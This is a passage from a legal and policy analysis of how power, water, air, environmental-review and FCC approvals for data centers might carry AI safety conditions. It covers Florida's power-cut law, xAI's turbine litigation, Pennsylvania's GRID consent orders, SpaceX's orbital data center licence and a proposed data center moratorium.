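Two of the law's electricity provisions are more closely related to AI safety. Utilities may not knowingly supply a large customer that is based in a "foreign country of concern" or that one owns or controls. The definition of a large customer includes companies that share a site under a colocation agreement, so the ban may reach tenants as well as owners. A challenger could compare the ban to the Massachusetts restrictions on trade with Burma.

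The law also bars any tariff or contract from hindering a power cut meant to "ensure public safety during an emergency or other exceptional circumstance". This is broader than the Texas law, which covers only grid emergencies. If Florida's legislature or governor lawfully ordered an AI developer to stop, the developer could not use its power contract to resist, though the Florida law does not give anyone new authority to order a cut.

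### The campus under two cooling designs

Water gives a city leverage only if the campus needs a lot of it. If the campus runs at full load through a hot day and all 500 MW becomes heat, it produces 12 million kilowatt-hours of heat in 24 hours. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours, so a campus cooled entirely by evaporation would lose about 17.6 million liters that day. According to Akinade and colleagues, data centers evaporate 70 to 90 percent of the water they withdraw. At 80 percent, the campus would have to withdraw 22 million liters, or 5.8 million gallons.

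Their other figures lead to a similar estimate. They use a standard 250 MW facility and compare rivers by the effect of withdrawing 14 million liters a day. If both figures describe the same site and the 250 MW is IT power, the example's 360 to 420 MW of IT power would need 20 to 24 million liters a day.

The alternative is a sealed loop that releases heat into the air through dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. After the first filling, it uses almost no water. Google chose air cooling for a planned data center in Uruguay after a severe drought and public opposition to its projected use of 7.6 million liters a day. The table is based on the assumptions that the 150 people on site use 75 liters each and that dry cooling raises the overhead on IT power from the bottom of Epoch AI's range to the top.

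| | Evaporative towers | Sealed loop with dry coolers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporated on a hot day | 17.6 million liters | None |
| Drawn from the city | 22 million liters | About 11,000 liters |
| Returned to the sewer | 4.4 million liters | About 11,000 liters |
| IT power available from 500 MW | 417 MW | 357 MW |

The first design would take well over half the capacity of a water system the size of Ypsilanti's, while the second would use about as much water as a small office. A developer that disliked a safety condition in its water contract could switch to dry coolers and give up perhaps 60 MW of computing. It would probably accept a condition that was easy to meet, such as naming its tenants, but not a cap on training.

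A drafter who wants to save water should also be careful with the term "closed loop". Rogers and colleagues describe closed-loop systems as a way to save water by recirculating it, but some data centers pass the loop's heat to an evaporative tower outside. The permit should limit how much water the site may evaporate instead of naming a type of cooling.

### What an air permit can include

Amazon's campus in Falls Township, Pennsylvania, needs an air permit for 280 gas engines of 3 MW each. The state had already approved 72 large diesel engines there. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP’s Role & Permit Procedures* (2026) told residents that the department could consider only comments about the item under review. That would exclude concerns about what Amazon's customers might do with the 840 MW of power.

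Some wording in the Clean Air Act is broader. Before a state approves a major new source of pollution in an area with clean air, the public may comment on alternatives and "other appropriate considerations". In areas that already violate a federal air standard, the applicant must show that the project's benefits significantly outweigh the environmental and social costs of its location, construction or modification. An opponent could call AI risk a social cost, but the statute ties that cost to where and how the developer builds, which doesn't determine how dangerous a model is.

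Even if an agency put an AI safety condition in an air permit, private groups might be unable to enforce it. The operating permit must label any term that the Clean Air Act does not require as not federally enforceable. The act's citizen-suit section, which lets private groups sue polluters, normally would not cover a term with that label, so only the state could enforce it. This matters because private groups have done most of the enforcing in the best-known dispute over an AI developer's turbines.

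### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. Local officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 in aerial photographs. In July 2025, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15.

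The company did much the same for Colossus 2 but put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where another agency was in charge. Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year. Its environmental agency told xAI that the turbines could count as mobile because they would stay attached to flatbed trailers, DeSoto County News reported. The plaintiffs suing xAI say each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026). Thermal footage showed turbines running without permits nearly two weeks after EPA ruled that such machines need them, according to Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

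xAI added turbines faster than Mississippi permitted them. It began with 18 in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The state approved a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, 2026, three weeks after a contentious public hearing. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* calls this "an absurdly short timeline". Wittenberg's *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (2026) notes that the approval also came a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The law center, which also represents the NAACP, appealed the permit in April, arguing that the state had relied on faulty data.

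On April 14, the NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in federal court, alleging that they had installed and run 27 turbines without permits. It sought penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). In May, it asked the judge to shut the turbines down until xAI had permits and pollution controls.

The federal government sided with xAI. It argued that the Constitution barred the NAACP's suit from continuing, but Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on October 19 (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). xAI also told a federal appeals court that the military relies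 on its Grok model for targeting.

On October 30, Judge Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air plan and that the NAACP had a right to sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The suit goes ahead, but as of early November, the court had not decided whether xAI broke the law or owed any penalty.

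These cases give little reason to expect an environmental agency to hold an AI developer to a safety condition. Air pollution is the agencies' own field, the federal rules are detailed, and a thermal camera can show that a turbine is running. The local agencies still accepted the company's description of its equipment and issued permits after the equipment was operating. A condition on model weights would be much harder to check, and the agency would know less about the subject.

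The penalties may not deter a large developer either. At Epoch AI's cost estimate, a campus the size of Colossus 2 costs about $34 billion, or nearly $19 million a day over five years. The penalty that the NAACP requested would add less than 1 percent to that daily cost. An order to switch the turbines off would cost xAI far more than the penalty.

### Pennsylvania's consent order

Pennsylvania offers data center developers earlier permit review if they accept additional requirements. Governor Josh Shapiro's *Executive Order 2026-05*, issued on August 18, 2026, applies to new permit applications for data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. A developer can sign a consent order, a contract that the state can enforce like an agency order, and promise to meet the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements. In return, the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP)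 reviews the developer's applications as they arrive, while the developer is still seeking local approvals, but issues no permit until those approvals are complete.

If the developer does not sign, DEP will not start its review until the project has every local approval and any water authorization it needs. It then holds back all permits until it has reviewed all the applications. The law firm Saul Ewing describes review for these developers as "paused". Pennsylvania has not formally stopped issuing permits, unlike New York and Oregon, which have done so for some projects. However, the law firm K&L Gates says in *Pennsylvania Data Center Executive Order Adds New Development and Permitting Requirements* (2026) that the GRID terms have become "a practical condition" of building.

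The terms cover much more than air and water. The template runs to 33 pages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). It requires a developer to supply enough new power capacity to cover its full demand, pay for grid upgrades, offer the municipality a community benefit agreement, and create at least 200 jobs at prevailing wages. It also limits generator use and requires at least three public air monitors. The developer waives its right to challenge the contents of the order. A developer that refuses to sign loses time and also the state's sales-tax exemption for data center equipment, which now requires a signed order.

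For two months, few companies accepted the offer. Malone (2026) reported in *Shapiro’s pivot* that none of the projects formerly on the state's fast track had signed by October 28. On December 4, DEP announced the first four orders, three with Amazon and one with the data center company QTS. PA Environment Digest's *Shapiro Administration Secures Binding Agreements With Amazon Data Centers* (2026) lists annual reports, outside verification, and $300 million from Amazon over five years to reduce other customers' electricity costs.

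The signed orders seem softer than the template in places. The template required 32 percent clean energy from 2035, while the announcement gives 2036. The template also proposed penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy promises, or $12.5 million to $50 million a day for a 500 MW campus. The announcement mentions only a flat $25,000 a day for any violation, about 0.3 percent of the $8.2 million a day that such a campus costs over five years. DEP had left these amounts open to negotiation, and Robinson, a governor's aide, told an audience that the orders had "some flexibility built in" (*Executive Order 2026-05 Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts*).

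#### Whether a state may sell priority

No developer has a right to be first in line, and an agency normally decides the order of its work. DEP must still apply the ordinary permit standards to a company that refuses the contract. A company that signs receives something valuable in return, as the developer in the Lake Tahoe case did. *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, from the environmental group PennFuture, also describes the process as voluntary.

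The counterargument is that the slow route may not be a real choice. It looks circular on paper, because DEP will not review a non-signer's applications until the project has its wastewater authorization, but DEP itself issues permits for discharging cooling water. The department will presumably interpret this sensibly, but a developer could cite it as evidence that the state never meant the slow route to work. The developer could also argue that a governor cannot add job and power requirements to the environmental statutes, and that DEP has in effect adopted a regulation without the usual public procedure.

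If a developer won such a case, the state would probably have to review its application in the ordinary way, but the signed contracts might remain in force. *Koontz* is less certain to help the developer, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether threatening a slower review is comparable to threatening to deny the permit. A delay that broke a statutory deadline, or lasted so long that it amounted to a refusal, would be much easier to challenge. Because signers waive their objections, the first serious challenge will probably come from a company that refused to sign.

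#### Adding AI safety terms

None of the four GRID areas (energy costs, transparency, jobs and the environment) covers harm from AI systems. But the state has already used permit priority to obtain wage and hiring terms unrelated to clean water, so it could ask for security terms too. Morgan Lewis notes that the program's duties may pass to tenants and affiliated companies, which would help the state apply security terms to an AI developer that only rents the building. The executive order also requires operating data centers to report the parent company of any entity that manages the site or uses at least half its capacity, which is a mild version of the duty to name tenants.

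A drafter could add a term like this to the order for the 500-megawatt campus:

> Within 90 days of starting operations, and every year after that, the developer must send the Department a letter from an independent assessor stating whether the site meets [named standard] for protecting model weights. The developer must require every tenant that trains AI models at the site to cooperate with the assessor.

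The term should stay in the contract and out of the permits. DEP may add GRID terms to a permit only "to the extent permitted by law", and the air and water statutes probably do not allow this one. In a permit, the state would also be acting as a regulator, not a landlord, so the contract would not protect the term from preemption by a federal statute.

Each added term also gives developers more reason to choose the slower review. Amazon and QTS signed after their projects had local approval, when faster state review was worth most to them. A large developer could easily provide a letter from an assessor, and it might accept outside testing if it already does such testing for other reasons. But it would not accept a limit on training at the site to save several months.

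### Environmental review requires a study

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency often begins with a short environmental assessment and prepares a longer impact statement if the effects may be significant. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency can approve a project even after finding that it will do serious damage.

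An agency could use evidence from a NEPA study to justify a safety condition under another law, and outsiders can use NEPA to delay an approval if the agency has ignored an important risk. Both uses depend on whether a risk from AI counts as an environmental effect.

#### The biotechnology cases

The best precedent for including it is *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Scientists at the University of California had altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves, and they wanted to spray it on a plot of potatoes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose rules governed the research, approved the experiment. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism, and an advocacy group sued.

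The D.C. Circuit upheld an order stopping the experiment because NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the plot. The judges found that NIH had not done enough work to show that the risk was insignificant, but they did not find that the experiment was dangerous. They also overturned a wider ban on NIH's approval of other releases. The scientists carried out their test in 1987, after further review.

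Courts have treated accidents at biological laboratories similarly. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), a federal judge stopped the Army from building a laboratory for testing dangerous germs and toxins at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah until it had properly studied the risks. Dugway is now one of the Army's planned data center sites. In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), decided under Massachusetts's own review law, the state's highest court faulted the study for a high-security Boston laboratory because it did not examine a worst-case release of a contagious pathogen or compare less crowded locations.

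These cases help answer two common objections to studying AI risk. An agency cannot ignore a hazard only because it is new, as engineered bacteria were in 1985. It also cannot ignore an unlikely accident if the consequences would be severe enough. In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit required the commission to consider both the probability and the consequences of accidents involving used nuclear fuel, unless the probability was so low that the risk was remote and speculative.

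#### The limits on what counts

*Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) sets the main limit on what NEPA covers. After the 1979 accident at one of the Three Mile Island reactors in Pennsylvania, the owner wanted to restart the other. Residents argued that the government had to study the psychological harm caused by fear of another accident. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress came from a risk that had not materialized.

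The decision excludes fear of an accident from environmental review but not the accident itself, since the commission had studied what a release of radiation would do. A federal agency therefore does not have to study neighbors' anxiety about advanced AI. Mass unemployment or widespread, convincing propaganda would be serious, but both also fall outside the review because they are not physical effects that reach people through the air, water or land. An epidemic caused with a model's help would be a physical effect, so the dispute would be about causation.

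*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) makes causation much harder to establish. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the board's impact statement, at more than 3,600 pages, needed more analysis of the oil wells the line would encourage and the refineries it would supply. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency does not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if its approval makes them foreseeable, and that courts must give the agency's choices substantial deference. Three justices agreed with the result, but on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of those effects.

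Suppose the campus did need an Army Corps of Engineers permit to fill a wetland. The Corps would approve the filling, the developer would build the campus, train a model and release it, and a stranger might then use the model to make a pathogen. An opponent could argue that the model, unlike a refinery in another state, is not a separate project, because the campus is built to produce it. That is the best answer to *Seven County*, but the harm would still occur later, elsewhere, and through another person's crime. The Corps also has no authority over AI models.

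Before *Seven County*, courts disagreed about whether environmental reviews must consider crimes. In 2006, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not categorically refuse to study a terrorist attack on a storage site for used fuel in California. It applied that ruling to a biological laboratory at Lawrence Livermore, and in 2012 it upheld the revised study, which did cover an attack. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held in 2009 that an attack on a nuclear plant was too far removed from the government's decision to renew the plant's license. Even the Ninth Circuit's rulings concerned attacks on a facility, and misuse of a product that the facility has sent around the world is further removed from the government's approval.

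Opponents would therefore have a realistic chance of forcing a federal agency to study AI risk in only a few situations:

- An AI system will control turbines, fuel or cooling at the site, and its failure could start a fire or release pollution.
- AI models will run a biology laboratory at the site. This case would closely resemble the Dugway one.
- The agency is itself paying for or directing the training of a model, so it has authority over the model as NIH had over the bacteria.

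If the agency is only leasing land, the lease terms affect how much it knows about the training planned there. Executive Order 14141 would have required each applicant to submit a training plan, so the agency could hardly have claimed that the training was unknown. The leases under the 2025 order don't provide similar information.

The deference that *Seven County* gives agencies also protects an agency that wants to study more than it has to. The Energy Department could include theft of model weights in its environmental study for a lease, and a developer would have trouble persuading a court that the extra chapter was unlawful. Congress set page limits and deadlines for these studies in 2023, so the chapter would have to be short.

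#### State review laws

The campus in the 500-megawatt example involves no federal decision, so only a state review law could apply. Some of these laws are stronger than NEPA. California generally requires agencies to adopt feasible measures that reduce a project's significant environmental effects. Washington State goes further and lets a city refuse a project or attach conditions under the review law itself. The city must base the condition on a specific environmental harm identified in the study and on a policy it has formally adopted.

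Washington's rules count the risk of explosion and the possible release of hazardous materials as environmental effects. A city there could adopt a policy on automated control of dangerous equipment, ask the developer to study what would happen if its AI system mishandled the gas turbines, and then require a test and a manual override. It could not easily set conditions on model releases this way, because publishing a model does not release material into the local environment. A city in a state with a weaker law could still ask for the study and use its findings to support the same requirements in a conditional use permit.

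## Spectrum and communications licences

Most large data centers, including the campus in the 500-megawatt example, need no FCC licence because their data travels over fiber. The FCC has much more control over the undersea cables that carry data between continents and over data centers in orbit, whose operators need radio to command the satellites when other links fail.

### Where the FCC has a say

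Section 301 of the Communications Act requires a licence to transmit by radio in the United States. A data center operator might want a microwave link while it waits for fiber, a dish that transmits to satellites, or a private mobile network for its guards and machines. But a private network can use part of the 3.5 GHz band under a general authorization, and Wi-Fi needs no individual licence either. If the FCC made model testing a condition of a microwave licence, the developer could avoid the condition by laying a cable.

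A company that lands an undersea cable in the United States needs a licence under the Cable Landing License Act of 1921. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in such cables. The act allows the president to withhold or revoke a licence to promote national security, and the FCC has exercised that power since 1954, with the State Department's approval. Zoning and water laws give their agencies no comparable national security power. The licence covers the cable and its landing stations, not the computers that send data through it.

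### From application to revocation

An applicant for a satellite licence describes its system, its frequencies and its owners, and the FCC invites comments. An opponent can file a petition to deny, which must give specific facts showing that the licence would be against the public interest. A petition based on AI risk would therefore need evidence about the applicant's models and an explanation of how the licence would lead to harm. The FCC must hold a hearing if the filings leave a substantial question of fact open, but it usually decides from the written filings.

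To grant the licence, the FCC must find that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". It can add conditions needed to carry out the Communications Act. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected radio networks' argument that the FCC could only prevent interference, writing that the act also gave it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". Someone proposing an AI condition could cite that sentence, but it was about radio programs. *NAACP v. FPC* later tied public-interest tests to the purpose of each statute, so a condition on what a satellite transmits would be easier to defend than one on AI training on its processors.

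An applicant that objects to a condition has 30 days to reject the licence and ask for a hearing. If it keeps the licence, it generally has to accept the terms. The FCC can fine a licensee that breaks them. Bode (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the agency in June over its fines on AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' location data. The FCC can also revoke a licence for a willful or repeated breach, after giving the company a chance to respond. The FCC has the burden of proof.

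### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026 to launch and operate up to one million satellites as data centers, a system now called Starmind. Days later it bought the AI developer xAI, so an AI condition in this licence would bind a company that makes models as well as operating data centers.

The satellites will normally send data by laser, to each other and to SpaceX's Starlink network. The FCC licenses radio but not laser links, and SpaceX requested two radio bands only as a backup. In a letter of May 29, SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that normally no satellites would be transmitting by radio. The company might occasionally use the backup radio to send the output of AI models to users before disposing of a satellite.

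SpaceX presented AI as a reason to approve the project quickly. In its *Waiver Requests*, it asked to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines and the usual procedure for considering competing satellite systems together. It argued that delay would hold back "much-needed energy efficient AI compute".

The objections were mostly about space. The satellite company Viasat and companies that run microwave links on the ground predicted radio interference. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other launches. Astronomers objected to bright satellites, and environmental groups to pollution from launches and burning debris. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) answers them under headings on orbits, interference, astronomy, the environment and waivers. In response to Amazon, SpaceX calculated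 that its satellites would take up 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers above the Earth. It also argued that the FCC has no jurisdiction over satellite brightness.

The FCC's staff then asked SpaceX about radio use, orbits, collision risk, fuel reserves and disposal. They did not ask what models the satellites would run or who could copy the weights. Someone may have raised the safety of AI models in the many informal public comments, but it did not become a disputed point in the case.

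On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved most of SpaceX's application to deploy satellites for data centers. It found that the satellites would serve the public interest and dismissed subjects outside its authority (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*).

| Objection | The FCC's response |
|---|---|
| Interference with other radio users | SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergencies, and must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference |
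| Collisions and debris | The plan is consistent with the debris rules, but the FCC deferred a request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere |
| Effects on astronomy | Outside the FCC's jurisdiction |
| Pollution of the atmosphere | Outside the FCC's jurisdiction |

None of the conditions listed in CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* concerns AI models. The duty to stop harmful transmissions resembles a shutdown procedure, but it would not stop the computing, because the satellites could still send results by laser.

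SpaceX may also never launch most of the satellites its licence covers. The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the million-satellite plan "a fantasy". Companies must usually deploy half their satellites within six years and the rest within nine, but SpaceX has seven years to launch its first and fourteen to launch them all, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). If it only met the 2038 milestone of 500,000 satellites, it would then need to add nearly 700 a day for two years. In March 2026, SpaceX told the FCC that it was operating more than 10,000 satellites.

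The FCC treated AI only as a benefit when it conditionally approved SpaceX's orbital data center plan. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), the FCC said the project could attract investment and support American leadership in AI. An opponent of the next orbital data center could argue that an agency that counts the benefits of AI must also consider its dangers. The FCC would reply that section 7 of the Communications Act makes it national policy to encourage new technologies and puts the burden of proof on their opponents, and that the Act doesn't mention dangerous models. The argument is still worth making, because courts sometimes overturn decisions that consider only one side of an issue, and the FCC is reviewing other orbital data center applications.

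The American Astronomical Society wanted the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. People worried about frontier AI could make a similar argument, but a gap in the law does not give the FCC power to fill it. In July, DarkSky International and two other environmental groups (2026) petitioned the FCC to study all such projects together under NEPA. SpaceX had argued that NEPA does not apply in space because the law excludes federal decisions whose effects are entirely outside the United States. If the petitioners won, the FCC would study launches, debris and the atmosphere, but *Seven County* would make it hard to add the misuse of an AI model to that study.

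A narrower AI condition would fit the FCC's existing work. It could read:

> No AI system may control a satellite's thrusters or radio transmitters until an independent engineer has tested it for that role and ground staff can override it.

The FCC could defend this condition as protection against collisions and interference, but not so easily a duty to test every model that runs on the satellites. A company facing that duty might also seek its licence abroad, although it would still need the FCC's permission to serve American customers by radio.

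### National-security agreements and cable rules

When foreign ownership or a foreign connection raises a security concern, the FCC asks other departments for advice. Executive Order 13913 of 2020 formalised the group that gives this advice, known as Team Telecom. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members. Team Telecom can recommend that the FCC approve the licence, refuse it, or approve it only if the company signs a security agreement. The FCC makes the final decision and usually makes compliance with any such agreement a condition of the licence.

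Google and Meta, two leading AI developers, signed such agreements in 2021 for the Pacific Light cable. They had planned to connect the United States to Hong Kong, but reduced the project to links with Taiwan and the Philippines after Team Telecom objected. The terms go well beyond spectrum, requiring the companies to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours.

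A company that breaks an agreement can lose its authorization. In 2021, the FCC revoked China Telecom's permission to provide telephone and data services in the United States, partly because it found that the company had broken security promises it made in 2007. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022), even though the FCC had held no live hearing.

In August 2025, the FCC also adopted new rules for undersea cables. Applicants must certify that they have a plan to manage cyber and physical security risks, and the FCC presumes it should refuse applicants controlled by a foreign adversary. A city could require a similar security plan for a data center, but the FCC has a firmer legal basis for doing so because the cable statute mentions national security.

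Team Telecom could plausibly ask a developer to encrypt model weights before sending them over a new cable, since a foreign state that tapped the cable could steal them. Team Telecom would have more trouble justifying a test of what the models can do. Its review also depends on a communications licence, so it cannot ask anything of an American developer that trains models in the United States and rents capacity on someone else's cable.

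### Commitments made to get a merger approved

The FCC must approve the transfer of a licence to a new owner, which gives it a say in many mergers. In March 2025, its chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly urged companies that wanted approvals to end their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. On May 15, Verizon promised in a letter to end its own. The next day, the FCC approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of the internet provider Frontier. In July, the film company Skydance promised that Paramount would have no DEI programs and that an ombudsman would review complaints of bias at CBS, which Paramount owned. The FCC approved Skydance's $8 billion merger with Paramount within days.

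These promises had little to do with radio frequencies. If the FCC had imposed them, it would have had to explain how they served the Communications Act, and the companies could have rejected the licence transfer and asked for a hearing. Because the companies offered them, neither side had a reason to go to court. The FCC had earlier imposed rules pressing radio stations to recruit more minority staff. A licensee challenged those rules, and the D.C. Circuit struck them down as unconstitutional in *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998).

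Outsiders can occasionally challenge a merger condition. When the cable company Charter bought Time Warner Cable in 2016, it accepted conditions including cheap broadband for poor households and free connections for online services. Some customers argued that these terms had raised their bills. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. FCC* (2020), the D.C. Circuit allowed them to challenge those two conditions and struck both down after the FCC declined to defend them on the merits. Most people could not challenge a promise to test AI models in this way, because they could not show that it had cost them money.

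An AI developer seeking FCC approval for a merger could offer to protect its model weights or let outsiders test its models, and the promise might stand for years. That would not prove that the FCC could require the same from a company that refused. The promises sought in merger reviews also depend on what the current chairman wants. A later chairman could release the company from its promise, or ask the next applicant to drop its safety commitments.

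### The limits of the FCC's authority

In 2008, the FCC ordered the internet provider Comcast to stop interfering with customers' file-sharing traffic. No statute expressly gave the FCC power over how internet providers manage their networks, so it relied on ancillary authority, an implied power to do what its express duties require. Under the test in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the subject must fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction over communication by wire and radio, and the rule must be reasonably ancillary to a specific duty Congress gave the agency. The D.C. Circuit held that the FCC failed the second part because it relied mainly on policy statements that created no duty.

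A rule on training AI models could fail both parts. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the same court held that the FCC could not require digital televisions to contain copy protection that took effect after a broadcast arrived, because the sets were no longer receiving a transmission by then. Training a model inside a data center is not a transmission. Sending a chatbot's answer to a user is a transmission, but the FCC would still need a specific duty to support the rule.

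These limits also restrict the FCC's power to displace state law. The agency dropped most of its own rules on internet providers and tried to stop states from making any. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down the blanket ban, reasoning that the FCC cannot preempt state law in areas it has no power to regulate.

### The proposed AI disclosure standard

The FCC first raised the preemption of state AI laws in September 2025, in a notice of inquiry about obstacles to building wired networks. Such a notice asks for comments and does not change the law. One possible basis was section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC preempt state and local rules that effectively prohibit a telecommunications service. A group of 23 state attorneys general, which Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* describes as bipartisan, replied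 that none of their AI laws is "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*). EPIC (2026) and two other groups also argued that Congress had not given the FCC jurisdiction to preempt these laws.

In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 called for the FCC to open a separate proceeding on whether an FCC disclosure standard for AI models should override conflicting state laws. FedScoop reported that when FCC Chairman Brendan Carr was asked about preemption in early 2026, he promised to start the proceeding and said, "We're open-minded on where that goes."

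The order set no fixed date for the FCC. Its 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department identifies the state laws it considers a problem, according to PolicyRisk's *White House Pushes One AI Rule to End State Law Madness*. If Commerce had met its March 11 deadline, the FCC would have had until early June. The FCC had apparently adopted no standard by early December 2026. On December 2, Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* covered a panel at which a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still offering competing views on federal preemption.

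If the FCC did adopt a standard, states could use *Comcast* and *Mozilla* to make a strong case against it. The agency's best defence would be to identify a specific duty that the standard supports, but after *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to its reading of the statute. If the courts upheld the standard, the clause most at risk in the draft permit for the 500-megawatt campus would be the requirement to send the city copies of AI incident reports. The site-security plan would probably be unaffected.

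A win for the FCC could also help people who want safety conditions in its licences. If a court agreed that the Communications Act covers the disclosure of AI risks, the FCC could no longer easily dismiss those risks as outside its jurisdiction when licensing an orbital data center.

### Norway and the United Kingdom

Norway's parliament gave its communications regulator, Nkom, direct responsibility for overseeing data centers in a new Electronic Communications Act, which took effect on January 1, 2025. Operators above a small size must register with Nkom and identify themselves and the services they offer. They must provide adequate security in peacetime, crisis and war, and report serious incidents. Nkom can inspect them and order improvements without waiting for an operator to request a radio licence or having to argue that the duties are ancillary to something else.

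When the government presented the plan in 2024, ministers said they wanted to know what data centers were doing and to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Registration could give Norway the information it would need for a rule on frontier AI, but the act doesn't require operators to test models or limit training.

The United Kingdom proposed a similar role for its communications regulator, Ofcom, in the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, introduced in November 2025. The bill as introduced covers data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for its own computing. Ofcom would regulate them with the technology department. Operators would have to manage security risks, report significant incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The most serious breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or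 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these duties would not take effect at royal assent, because ministers would first have to make regulations.

A 500 MW campus in Britain would be far above either threshold. If hackers broke into its networks and copied a model's weights, the operator might have to report it as a security incident. If a tenant's own employee stole the weights, or the tenant deliberately released a dangerous model, the operator might not have to report it, because the bill protects the data center's systems and the services that depend on them. To cover those cases, Parliament would have to put duties on the AI developer as well, and Ofcom would need staff who can evaluate models.

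## Withholding approvals until AI safety rules exist

Few agencies that approve spectrum, water, zoning or power have clear authority to require model testing, so some lawmakers propose that public bodies withhold approval of new AI data centers until a legislature passes AI safety rules. The usual tool is a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting, reviewing or granting applications.

The council in the 500-megawatt example can stop the campus without a moratorium by voting against the rezoning that the farmland needs. A moratorium matters more where the zoning code allows data centers by right.

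### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow AI development and give democracy time to catch up. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* begins with warnings about AI rather than complaints about electricity bills. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", and a 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

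Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its purpose, if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack. This second test would cover a typical AI facility even if its developer denied that it would run AI there, but not a 30 MW site that stores bank records in ordinary air-cooled racks. A 5 MW site that runs AI models might fall under the ban, because the 20 MW threshold does not apply to the "at scale" test.

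Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so the ban would also stop half-built projects. It would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs; and
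- new AI data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs. Affected communities must also be able to approve or reject them.

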